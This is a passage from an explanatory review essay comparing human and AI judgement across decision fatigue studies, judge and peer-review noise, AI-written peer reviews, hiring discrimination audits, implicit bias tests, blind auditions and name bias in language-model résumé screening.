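These Bayes factors make the study look more decisive than it is, because they depend on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis allows for. Andersson and colleagues allowed for an extremely wide range. For urgency, they put more than two-thirds of the weight on differences of over four levels, the full width of the scale. With a range that wide, the Bayes factor strongly favours "no effect" whenever the real difference is small. If they had instead expected effects of around a tenth of a standard deviation, the urgency result in the shift comparison would have favoured fatigue by roughly 2.5 to 1, which is too weak to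 settle the question.

The intervals are a better guide. Andersson and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or an odds ratio of 1.5, which is half the size of the effect among the surgeons, and all four intervals exclude an effect that large. The study is strong evidence against the kind of fatigue that earlier research reported, but it doesn't rule out an effect too small to matter much on a helpline.

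### How a change in callers can look like fatigue

The same helpline data show a pattern that looks a lot like decision fatigue. The nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3 per cent at 6 p.m. and 21.1 per cent at midnight. Andersson and colleagues remark that they could have argued for fatigue in good faith from a chart of these ratings.

They think the rise probably reflects local clinics' opening hours and a change in who calls. Suppose, for example, that nurses always give the top rating to half of callers with a serious problem and to one in twenty of the rest. If serious problems make up 22 per cent of calls in the morning, about 15 per cent of calls get the top rating. If people with minor complaints wait until the next day, and serious problems rise to 36 per cent of calls at night, the figure becomes 21 per cent, even though the nurses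 judge callers in the same way.

Night shifts also have mostly their own staff, so the chart partly compares different nurses. When Andersson and colleagues compared tired and fresh nurses at the same hour, very little of the rise remained, though they did not prove that callers explain all of it.

The result comes from only three regional units of one service in one country, where specialist nurses work ordinary shifts with decision-support software. The researchers also had no direct measure of how tired the nurses felt, and they had to infer breaks from gaps between calls.

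The study also didn't measure whether the ratings were correct. If tired nurses overrated some callers and underrated as many others, the average would stay the same while the number of mistakes went up. The test of usual ratings would catch a nurse who fell back on habit, but it might miss one whose judgements had become more random. The study therefore shows that the nurses' ratings hardly shifted in the two ways the theory predicts, but not that the ratings were accurate.

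The ten doctors and nurse practitioners interviewed for *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* (2025) were aware of decision fatigue over a shift and deliberately used strategies to keep their decisions steady. If these strategies work, they could allow people to feel worn out and still decide much as they did at the start of the shift.

### Newer studies that report an effect

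Researchers have continued to report decision fatigue since 2024, but their designs don't solve the Swedish problem. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) analysed 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian GPs. They numbered each GP's patients through the day and took a higher number to mean more fatigue. They expected tired GPs to prescribe more of the drugs that patients often ask for, and fewer preventive drugs, which take more explaining.

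For every 15 more patients seen, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by 8.7 per cent. The odds fell by 21.9 per cent for statins, which lower cholesterol, and by 25 per cent for osteoporosis drugs. These results fit the prediction of decision fatigue. Opioid prescribing showed no clear change, and prescribing of benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, fell although it was predicted to rise.

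All the results except the fall in benzodiazepines also appeared in records from 2000 to 2003, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But that analysis used the same design, so it has the same weaknesses. Maier and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and several other characteristics, but not for the reason for their visit. If people book routine check-ups for early in the day, and those who fall ill that morning get the later appointments, antibiotic prescriptions will rise over the day and statin prescriptions will fall, however alert the GP is.

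Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, studied two million consultations by 317 doctors in the Israeli military. They used the hour of the day as their measure of fatigue and did not adjust for differences between patients. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4 per cent of consultations at 8 a.m. and 8.0 per cent at 4 p.m. A soldier who wakes up with a fever probably goes to the clinic in the morning, which could produce the same trend without fatigue.

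Emergency referrals rose from 2.3 per cent to 3.0 per cent by noon, dropped to 2.4 after lunch and climbed back to 3.0. That looks more like fatigue and recovery, although the differences are small. Antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections, the outcome that made decision fatigue famous in medicine, showed no consistent trend. Gutman and colleagues interpret less sick leave and more referrals as signs of fatigue. But with six outcomes and no firm rule about which way each should move, some are likely to fit that interpretation even if fatigue has no effect.

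Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, looked for fatigue that builds up over a run of working days. They searched the records of 43 doctors at two American hospitals for events such as very low blood sugar, or prescriptions for two drugs that work against each other. These events were no more likely late in a run of shifts than early, but each extra patient a doctor saw in a day raised the odds of at least one event by 10.7 per cent.

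Kruer and colleagues interpret this as a warning about heavy workloads. They may be right, but a doctor with more patients also has more opportunities for something to go wrong. Events occurred on about 23 per cent of days, and the median doctor saw 13 patients. If every patient carried the same small risk, a fourteenth patient would raise the odds of an event by about 9 per cent without any decline in the doctor's judgement.

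Reviews that count studies can hide these problems. *Does decision fatigue impact on surgical outcomes?* (Ijaz and Whiteway, 2024) found nine studies, of which six reported an effect, two reported none and one was mixed. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) mentions both the failed laboratory replications and the Swedish result, but still lists ten causes of decision fatigue drawn from 23 articles. If those six studies share a weakness, they don't independently confirm the effect. A single study that compares tired and fresh people on the same cases should count for more, and on that evidence decision fatigue is a poor reason to replace helpline nurses.

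### Lost sleep and very long shifts

The evidence that lost sleep impairs people is stronger than the evidence that making many decisions on an ordinary day does. Researchers have measured its effects on skills directly. In a study of surgical trainees cited in *Whether the start time of elective lung surgery impacts perioperative outcomes*, fatigue and lost sleep impaired both physical coordination and thinking. Kahol and colleagues found impairments from fatigue comparable to those from alcohol intoxication, according to *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon* (2026). Gerdes and colleagues found that fatigue also impaired senior surgeons, though less than trainees.

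*Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon* presents these findings as evidence of decision fatigue. This conflates decision fatigue with exhaustion, which may impair a surgeon's performance however many decisions she has made that day. The Swedish result does not contradict the research on exhaustion, since the nurses in the shift comparison worked in the daytime and had been on duty for less than a working day.

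The evidence is less clear on how much exhaustion harms patients. Some studies have linked operations that start late in the day to more complications, more deaths and longer hospital stays, while others have found no association. Work outside normal hours also involves more handovers between staff, fewer resources and different levels of expertise, so worse results at night are not necessarily caused by surgeons' tiredness.

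Where exhaustion is the problem, the direct remedy is a shorter shift or a protected night's sleep. The United States has taken some steps in this direction. After the widely publicised death of a patient named Libby Zion, investigators found that the trainee doctor involved had long been overworked, and the case led to major reforms in how American hospitals train doctors.

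## Experts who disagree: asylum judges and scientific referees

The parole and nursing studies tested whether people decide differently as the day goes on. Other studies have tested the simpler question of whether two people reach the same decision on the same case, and often they don't. This is probably the best-replicated claim about human reviewers. Researchers have found this disagreement, called noise, in new data and in different legal systems, and again when they repeated a large experiment seven years later. But the amount of noise varies widely from task to task, and its existence doesn't show that a machine would judge better.

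### How random assignment reveals noise

A judge who grants asylum to few people may be strict, or may hear weak claims. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) explains why comparing judges in different American cities can mislead. Success depends strongly on nationality, and asylum seekers tend to settle near people from their own country, so a court in Florida hears many claims from Cubans and one in San Francisco hears many from Indians.

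Random assignment within a court solves most of this problem. If a clerk or a computer assigns cases at random, each judge should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so a large gap between two judges' grant rates must come from the judges. Researchers can use this method without knowing the right answer in any single case, which is why they also use it to study bail judges.

In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) applied this reasoning to the American asylum system. Their data included 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another. Those two judges were the extremes, but half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that were more than 50 per cent above or below the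 court's average. In one regional asylum office, some officers approved no Chinese applicants, while others approved as many as 68 per cent.

The gaps have persisted. TRAC, a research project that compiles American court records, found that individual judges' refusal rates for asylum claims in San Francisco ranged from 1.3 to 91.6 per cent in the six years to September 2024. Some of that spread is luck, because equally strict judges will not receive equal cases. TRAC counted only judges with at least 100 decisions. If 50 equally strict judges made 100 decisions each, the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates would typically be no more than about 22 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 90.

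Cases are not always assigned at random, since some judges work on special dockets with their own mix of cases. TRAC has therefore also compared how judges in the same city decided cases from applicants of the same nationality who had lawyers. Among nine Los Angeles judges who heard Armenian cases, the rates still differed by 49 points.

The evidence that decisions in these courts depend on which judge hears the case is much stronger than the evidence that they depend on hot weather. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, sided with Spamann in the dispute over the weather claim.

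### A court where computers choose the judges

Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, looked for noise in Switzerland's asylum appeals court. Their study uses a new method and isn't a strict replication, but it is a useful test of whether the American result is peculiar to America.

Swiss software assigns each appeal to three judges according to language, urgency and workload. Hangartner and colleagues checked that this worked as intended. For example, appellants with a lawyer or paralegal were 11 percentage points more likely to win, but they were no more likely to get a lenient judge. The analysis covered 1,739 appeals from 2007. The court publishes only the panel's joint decision, so the researchers inferred each judge's leaning from the results of all the panels that judge sat on.

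Parliament elects the judges, and most have a known party affiliation. If each judge decided alone, those from the left-wing Social Democrats would grant about 20.3 per cent of comparable appeals, and those from the right-wing Swiss People's Party about 4.8 per cent. The most lenient individual judge would grant 34.7 per cent and the strictest 4.6 per cent.

Hangartner and colleagues estimate that at least 8.4 per cent of appeals would have ended differently before another panel. This figure assumes that judges agree on which appeals are stronger and disagree only about how strong an appeal must be to succeed. If the judges' rankings had nothing in common beyond the appellant's country of origin, the figure would be 26.9 per cent. The researchers think the true figure is closer to 8.4 per cent.

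A different panel would have changed the result in 8 per cent of the appeals, and about half of those changes would have turned a success into a refusal. Only 19.4 per cent of the appeals succeeded, so at least one in five successful appellants would have lost in front of a different panel.

### Why disagreement is not the same as inaccuracy

Two judges can read the evidence equally well and still disagree, because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. A judge can send someone back to persecution, or grant asylum to someone who doesn't qualify. Suppose two judges agree on each applicant's chance of persecution, but the first thinks the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, while the other judge thinks they are equally bad. The first judge should grant asylum whenever the chance of persecution is above 10 per cent, and the other only when it is above 50 per cent. If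 the applicants' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the first judge will approve 90 in every hundred and the other 50.

The applicants still have good reason to complain, since the law is supposed to set one standard for everybody. But better prediction wouldn't settle this kind of disagreement. Somebody has to decide how much risk is enough to grant asylum, and a court that used a machine would have to make that choice first.

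Noise sets a minimum error rate. If a case has one right answer and two panels disagree about it, at least one of them must be wrong, so the panels' average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. For the Swiss court, that is at least 4.2 per cent. Noise doesn't set a maximum, because panels that always agree could always be wrong.

A smaller gap between judges isn't necessarily an improvement. In TRAC's 2024 figures, Miami judges' refusal rates across all nationalities ranged from 68.5 to 97.5 per cent, a much narrower range than San Francisco's. The Miami judges may be applying the law more evenly, or most of them may be too strict. A government can also narrow the range by dismissing the judges at one end. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* describes such dismissals in New York. If those judges were applying the law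 correctly, removing them would make the court more consistent but less accurate.

### Two committees judge the same papers

Scientific publishing allows a more direct test, because an organiser can send one paper to two sets of reviewers. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has done this twice. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014, when they led the conference's reviewing, and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They did not tell the committees that a paper had a duplicate.

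| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Differences expected if committees drew lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been different if the organisers had run the process again. The committees disagreed only about a third less than they would have if each had accepted the same share of papers at random. The 2014 sample was small, so its figure of one half was uncertain, but the larger experiment closely replicated it.

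Some of the disagreement was over papers that could reasonably have gone either way. The senior reviewers marked which decisions were borderline, and if those count as agreement, the 2021 figure falls from 23 to 16 per cent. But the 23 per cent figure counts as agreement 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Without those papers, it would be 26.6 per cent. In 24 cases, one committee unanimously wanted to accept the paper and the other unanimously wanted to reject it.

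Committees disagreed most about which papers were best. In 2021 one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

Reviewers' scores were also poor predictors of which accepted papers would become influential. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked the 414 accepted papers from 2014 and found a correlation of 0.05 between score and citations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This may be partly because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, so there was less variation in score to correlate with citations. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced, the correlation was 0.22. Reviewers were somewhat better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones, although one rejected paper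 was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

Citations are a poor measure of quality, since a careful paper on an unfashionable subject may attract few. There may also be no single correct ranking for reviewers to find. In a companion survey in 2021, co-authors who ranked their own joint papers disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

### Whether AI writes better reviews

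If human referees are this noisy, a machine could improve on them without being perfect. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for machine reviewers. It used 124 draft papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to help academics improve their work before they submit it to a journal. These reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated theirs as high or very high quality.

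King and Worthington had the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 review each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the human experts and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews without being told which was which. To stop it from rewarding irrelevant comments, the researchers first fixed a list of topics that mattered for each paper.

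In King and Worthington's comparisons, the AI review ranked higher 87 to 100 per cent of the time, overall and in every area of reviewing. The AI reviews contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors who judged a sample without knowing who had written each review also preferred the AI's in the large majority of cases.

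King and Worthington cite research showing that AI models can favor AI-written text, and they tested for this bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. The editors' verdicts are a better safeguard because the editors don't share a model's bias. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that editors who haven't read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers can't judge how deep a review goes. That objection is fair, but it means the editors could miss faults in the human reviews as well as in the AI's.

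A bigger limitation is that the rapidPeer reviewers gave advice and did not decide which papers deserved publication. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the papers improved after revision, or what would happen if all of science switched to AI reviewing. They also compared the human alone with the AI alone, so their results don't show what an expert would add to the AI's review. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, sensibly suggests that AI may be able to do the reviewer's job of improving papers, while an accountable editor still decides what to publish.

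### AI reviews for 22,977 papers

The largest trial so far kept the human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that every paper in full review at AAAI-26, another big AI conference, received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It gave no scores or recommendations.

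Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, rating reviews from −2 to 2 on nine criteria. They preferred the AI reviews on six. The AI's biggest leads were in finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They rated it worse on the other three, finding it more likely to exaggerate minor issues, make technical errors of its own and give unhelpful suggestions. Their most common written complaint was that it judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

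People chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from a machine, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have affected the ratings. Their other answers suggest that human and AI reviewers notice different things. Among committee members, 47 per cent said the AI had found problems that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent said it had missed points that a human would probably have noticed. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper.

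Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 flaws in published papers to see how many the system would find. It caught 64 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for a model given a single simple prompt. This shows that the design of an AI reviewer matters, but no human reviewers took the test, so we can't tell whether a person would have done better.

Smaller studies disagree on whether human or AI reviews are better. King and Worthington mention a study of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews were by AI. Li cites a third, by Lemberger and colleagues, in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. In CMU's Paper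 Reviewer project, where scientists judged the reviews, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the best-rated human on 48.6 per cent of papers.

These studies used different models, instructions and judges, so they don't necessarily contradict one another. Together, they support using AI reviews to find errors and suggest improvements. The case for letting AI decide which papers to accept is much weaker. Li points out that no study has yet tested AI reviews in an ordinary journal cycle, where authors must answer every comment.

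### Agreement between machines

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI reviewers give scores. They had AI models review 60 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference and analysed all 75,800 of the conference's official reviews. A detection tool had classed about a fifth of those official reviews as AI-written.

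The models' reviews of the same paper were more alike than human reviews were, and the models repeated stock questions from one paper to the next. One phrase asking how the method would handle something appeared in 22 per cent of one model's reviews, while no phrase was that common in the human reviews. Each such review can look reasonable and still add little to the others.

AI scores correlated at 0.49 with other AI scores but at only 0.15 with human ones. The 0.49 isn't alarming in itself, because the average scores of the two NeurIPS committees correlated at between 0.55 and 0.59. The 0.15 is more informative. If AI scores agreed with each other because they tracked the quality of papers, and human scores tracked it too, the AI scores should have agreed more with the human ones. They could reflect merits that people miss, but without an independent measure of quality nobody can tell that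 apart from a shared mistake.

Human scores also predicted the conference's final decisions better. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82 per cent of the time and the higher average AI score 71 per cent of the time. This comparison favours the humans because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise. The people making the decisions had also read the scores, so the comparison partly measures whose opinion they followed.

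Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers are easy to fool. When they had a model rewrite papers without adding new research, AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, enough to matter for a borderline paper. The changes were mostly stylistic, and many of the more substantial ones were interpretations that the results didn't support. The test covered only AI reviewers, so the same changes may also sway people. But a method that works on a widely used model works wherever people use that model, while learning to please one human referee helps an author little with the next.

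Baumann and colleagues showed that AI judgements of quality respond to style, which is the part of their work most relevant to King and Worthington's result. They did not test whether AI judges prefer AI-written reviews. They also used older models than King and Worthington did, and newer models may be harder to sway. An organisation would need to check that before giving the newer models' scores any weight.

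### Reducing noise without removing people

The standard remedy for noise is to average several independent judgements. If reviewers' errors are unrelated, averaging *k* judgements divides the variance of those errors by *k*. Going from one reviewer to three removes two-thirds of the variance, but going from three to six removes only another sixth of the original variance. Cortes and Lawrence found the same diminishing returns when they simulated a conference with more reviewers per paper.

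Real panels may gain less than this. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for generous and harsh markers, half of the variation in a reviewer's score came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. On that estimate, the average scores of two three-person panels should correlate at about 0.75. The correlation in their experiment was 0.55, so individual opinion may play a larger part than they estimated.

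For the Swiss court, Hangartner and colleagues calculate that 10.3 per cent of results would depend on who heard the appeal if the chair decided every case alone, compared with 8.4 per cent under the existing panel system. That is a reduction of just under a fifth, though the estimates are uncertain and the true figure could be quite different. The reduction isn't larger partly because the panel members don't judge independently. The chair writes a draft, the other two read it, and in about 45 per cent of cases the chair's preference decides the result. The court could easily try having all three judges record a view before anyone sees the draft.

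Discussing cases does not replace independent judgment. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' scores barely changed after reviewers discussed the papers, going from 0.575 to 0.586.

In *structured scoring*, reviewers rate several qualities separately and a fixed rule combines the ratings. Cortes and Lawrence recommend it for conferences, with separate marks for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, because some reviewers may now care most about rigour and others about originality. They didn't test the idea. A fixed rule can stop reviewers from weighing the qualities differently, but it can't make them agree on each quality. In Cortes and Lawrence's own data, NeurIPS reviewers also judged each paper's likely impact, and the two committees agreed on this less than on overall quality, with a correlation of 0.27. Part of that difference may come from the format,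 since reviewers could choose only between high and low impact.

The evidence that guidelines and training help is encouraging but weak. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended more training and stronger appeals for asylum judges, and rejected quotas. TRAC reports that a concerted effort by the American immigration courts, urged by the attorney general, seemed to narrow the gaps between judges while it lasted. There was no comparison group, and the gains could fade when attention moved elsewhere. Since 2006, TRAC has also let judges compare their refusal rates with their colleagues'. The gaps in New York were about as wide in 2024 as in 2007, so information alone has not been enough to narrow them.

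AI can also help human reviewers without replacing their judgement. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, organisers tested an AI system that gave reviewers comments on their reviews. According to Baumann and colleagues, 27 per cent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews.

The evidence on noise supports changing how experts work much more clearly than it supports removing them. More independent opinions per case should help where the stakes justify the extra work, and an AI review could be one of those opinions if its mistakes differ from people's. Using a single model for every case could give all applicants or authors the same treatment, but it would also remove the disagreement that now alerts people to a problem. The model would still make errors, and asking it again, or asking another model trained on similar data, would do little to reveal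 them.

Disagreement between reviewers at least gives people a second chance. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found 427 in other journals and conferences, many of them prestigious. If all of those venues had relied on the same model, a good paper that the model scored too low could have been rejected by every one.

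## Recruiters and discrimination in hiring

Unlike noise, which can hurt any applicant, bias keeps hurting the same groups. Companies that screen job applicants with software often present it as more objective than prejudiced recruiters. Researchers have repeatedly found discrimination in real job markets. However, people also cite two famous findings that are much weaker than this research, and the software has biases too.

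### Equivalent applications with different names

In a *correspondence audit*, researchers answer real job advertisements with fake applications and vary one characteristic at random, such as whether the name sounds Black or white. The applications are otherwise equivalent, so if the gap in employers' replies is too large to be due to chance, employers must be reacting to the name.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes an audit in which researchers sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest American companies. Each job received four applications with distinctively Black names and four with distinctively white ones. Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25 per cent to about 23.

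Most firms showed a small racial gap, and a few showed a very large one. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method expected to produce no more than about one false positive among them. Men and women heard back equally often on average because firms that favoured men offset firms that favoured women.

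Many other audits have found racial discrimination. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) pooled 2,928 results from audits of hiring and rental housing around the world. Less precise studies tended to report larger racial gaps, which suggests that some small studies that found little or no gap were never published. After the researchers corrected for this, a racial gap remained, and it was larger in hiring than in housing. There was no clear average gap between men and women after the same correction. An earlier meta-analysis, *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021), found that ethnic discrimination in hiring had fallen in Europe, but found no clear recent trend for other kinds of hiring discrimination.

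This is strong evidence of bias, but it covers employers' first replies, not final job offers. It also measures a company's whole hiring process, which may already include software. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little between the outside providers that run companies' hiring websites, so screening algorithms probably don't explain why some firms discriminate more than others. That comparison would miss a bias shared by all the providers' software.

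Firms that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps. Centralising recruitment may therefore reduce discrimination without removing recruiters, although firms that centralise could differ in other ways.

### Implicit bias tests

The best-known test of unconscious prejudice is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words and pictures. In one part, Black faces share a response key with pleasant words, and in another, with unpleasant words. Someone who is slower in the first part is scored as preferring white people. People often cite these scores as evidence that recruiters discriminate without knowing it, but the scores support that claim only if they predict behaviour.

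Early evidence suggested that scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predicted discriminatory behaviour. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis co-written by the test's inventor, Anthony Greenwald, found an average correlation of 0.236 between race IAT scores and such behaviour, compared with 0.117 for questionnaires about racial attitudes. In 2013 a team led by Frederick Oswald pooled a broader set of results and found a correlation of 0.148 for the IAT.

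Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, traced most of the difference to which results each team counted. For example, Oswald's team had included behaviour towards white people alone, which the theory behind the test does not predict. Excluding such results raised the correlation to 0.204. In their reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald's team maintained that all the meta-analyses show that the test is a poor predictor.

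Later estimates are lower still. The research blog Replication Index gives 0.097 for 2019. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* found 0.079 across 250 outcomes, not all of them about race.

If half of all recruiters discriminated and half scored high on the test, a correlation of 0.236 would mean that about 62 per cent of the high scorers discriminated, compared with 38 per cent of the low scorers. A correlation of 0.079 would mean 54 and 46 per cent, so an employer who dismissed the high scorers would be choosing almost at random.

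The most careful recent test of whether implicit measures predict discrimination is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. *On the Relationship Between Indirect Measures of Black Versus White Racial Attitudes* (2026) tested 2,114 white Americans on laboratory tasks designed to reveal discrimination. Questionnaires explained about 45 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and implicit measures explained only about 2.5 per cent more. This reverses the 2009 finding that the Implicit Association Test predicts racial discrimination better than people's own answers. The behavioural tasks were not very reliable, so both percentages are approximate.

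Greenwald and colleagues argue that even small correlations matter, because a slight bias can affect millions of people, or the same person many times. A slight bias in behaviour could do that, but as Replication Index points out, a correlation doesn't show that the associations the test measures cause the behaviour. There is some evidence from real recruiters in Sweden. Rooth's *Automatic Associations and Discrimination in Hiring* found that recruiters whose negative associations with Arab-Muslim men were one standard deviation stronger were five percentage points less likely to invite them to interview.

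The test may therefore reveal something about recruiters as a group, but it is a poor way to identify which ones discriminate. This weakness does not affect the correspondence audits, which recorded what employers did.

### Auditions behind a screen

From the 1970s, many American orchestras used a screen to hide auditioning musicians from the judges. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, studied the records of eight orchestras and reported that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50 per cent and her chance of winning a final severalfold. Politicians and TED speakers repeated the result, and it became a standard argument for hiding applicants' identities.

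In the full data, women did slightly worse relative to men when auditions were blind. Goldin and Rouse suggested that blind auditions had attracted more women who were less qualified, though they could not confirm this. They therefore focused on musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The table gives the share who succeeded in each round and the number of attempts.

| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
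|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 20.0% of 20 | 13.3% of 15 | 8.3% of 12 | 0% of 8 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |

The 50 per cent claim probably comes from the first row, where women's success rate rose from 19.3 to 28.6 per cent. The claim about finals is based on very few people, with four of 17 attempts succeeding behind a screen and two of 23 without one. In the semifinals, the screen seemed to hurt women's chances.

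After adjusting for the year, the instrument and other differences, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen helped women relative to men by 11 percentage points in the first kind of preliminary round and 33 points in finals. The standard errors were about 7 and 18 points, so neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The estimated effect on being hired was about 1 point, which was also not significant. A separate analysis of orchestras' membership lists gave an estimate of 7.5 points, also too imprecise to rule out zero.

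Goldin and Rouse acknowledged most of this. They wrote that some of their results were not significant and that one persistently went in the opposite direction, and they relied on the overall weight of the evidence. People who retold the findings usually left out these caveats.

Critics re-examined the study in 2019. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, which works through the study's tables one by one, notes that the most impressive result in the main table is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out where the 50 per cent came from, as Flam (2019) reported in *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* Goldin replied that the figure applied only to certain stages and to people who had auditioned both with and without a screen. Flam is right that noisy data do not prove the screen had no effect.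 The study leaves the question open, so it cannot support the confident claim that blind auditions increased the hiring of women.

*Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) reports that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after introducing blind auditions. Like the original study, it relies on when orchestras chose to adopt the screen, and other things may have changed at the same time.

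Clearer evidence comes from a randomised experiment in which 245 reviewers judged 657 submissions to a neuroscience conference (Uchida 2025, *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*). Every submission went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Reviewers who saw names scored students' papers almost 0.25 standard deviations below other papers. Hiding the names shrank that gap by more than 60 per cent and the gap between authors from top-ranked and other institutions by about 30 per cent. It had no significant effect on the gap between men and women.

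The papers that blind reviewers would have accepted were about as good, judged by citations five years later, as those chosen by reviewers who saw the names, so hiding the names removed little useful information. Reviewing conference papers differs from hiring, but the experiment shows that hiding identities can remove a bias with little loss of quality.

The effect of hiding names depends on whom the reviewers favour. *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019), from the American advocacy group Independent Women, cites an Australian trial in which hiding names reduced the number of women on shortlists, as one would expect if the reviewers had been favouring women. An employer therefore needs to know which gender its own reviewers favour before it can predict what hiding names will do. The American audit found that some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

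### Language models as recruiters

Researchers can audit a language model the way they audit employers, by changing the name on a résumé and comparing the results. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) found significant discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men. According to a University of Washington summary, the three models they tested favoured white-associated names 85 per cent of the time and female-associated names 11 per cent of the time. The models never favoured Black men's names over white men's. Cutting résumés down to a name and job title made biased outcomes 22.2 per cent more common, TechRepublic reported in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. This is a particular concern for people with little work experience to list.

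The 85 per cent figure cannot be compared with the 2.1-point gap among American employers, because it is a count of how often the models favoured white names, while the gap is a measure of how much difference a name made. A model that always put white applicants very slightly ahead would score 100 per cent on the first measure, but Black applicants would lose few interviews as a result.

Audits disagree about which sex the models favour. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a GPT model favoured both Black and white women, whereas the models in Wilson and Caliskan's audit mostly favoured men. The studies used different models and ways of judging résumés, so both results could be correct. A model's biases may also change over time, according to the 2024 study. An employer therefore can't assume that a published audit applies to the system it is about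 to buy.

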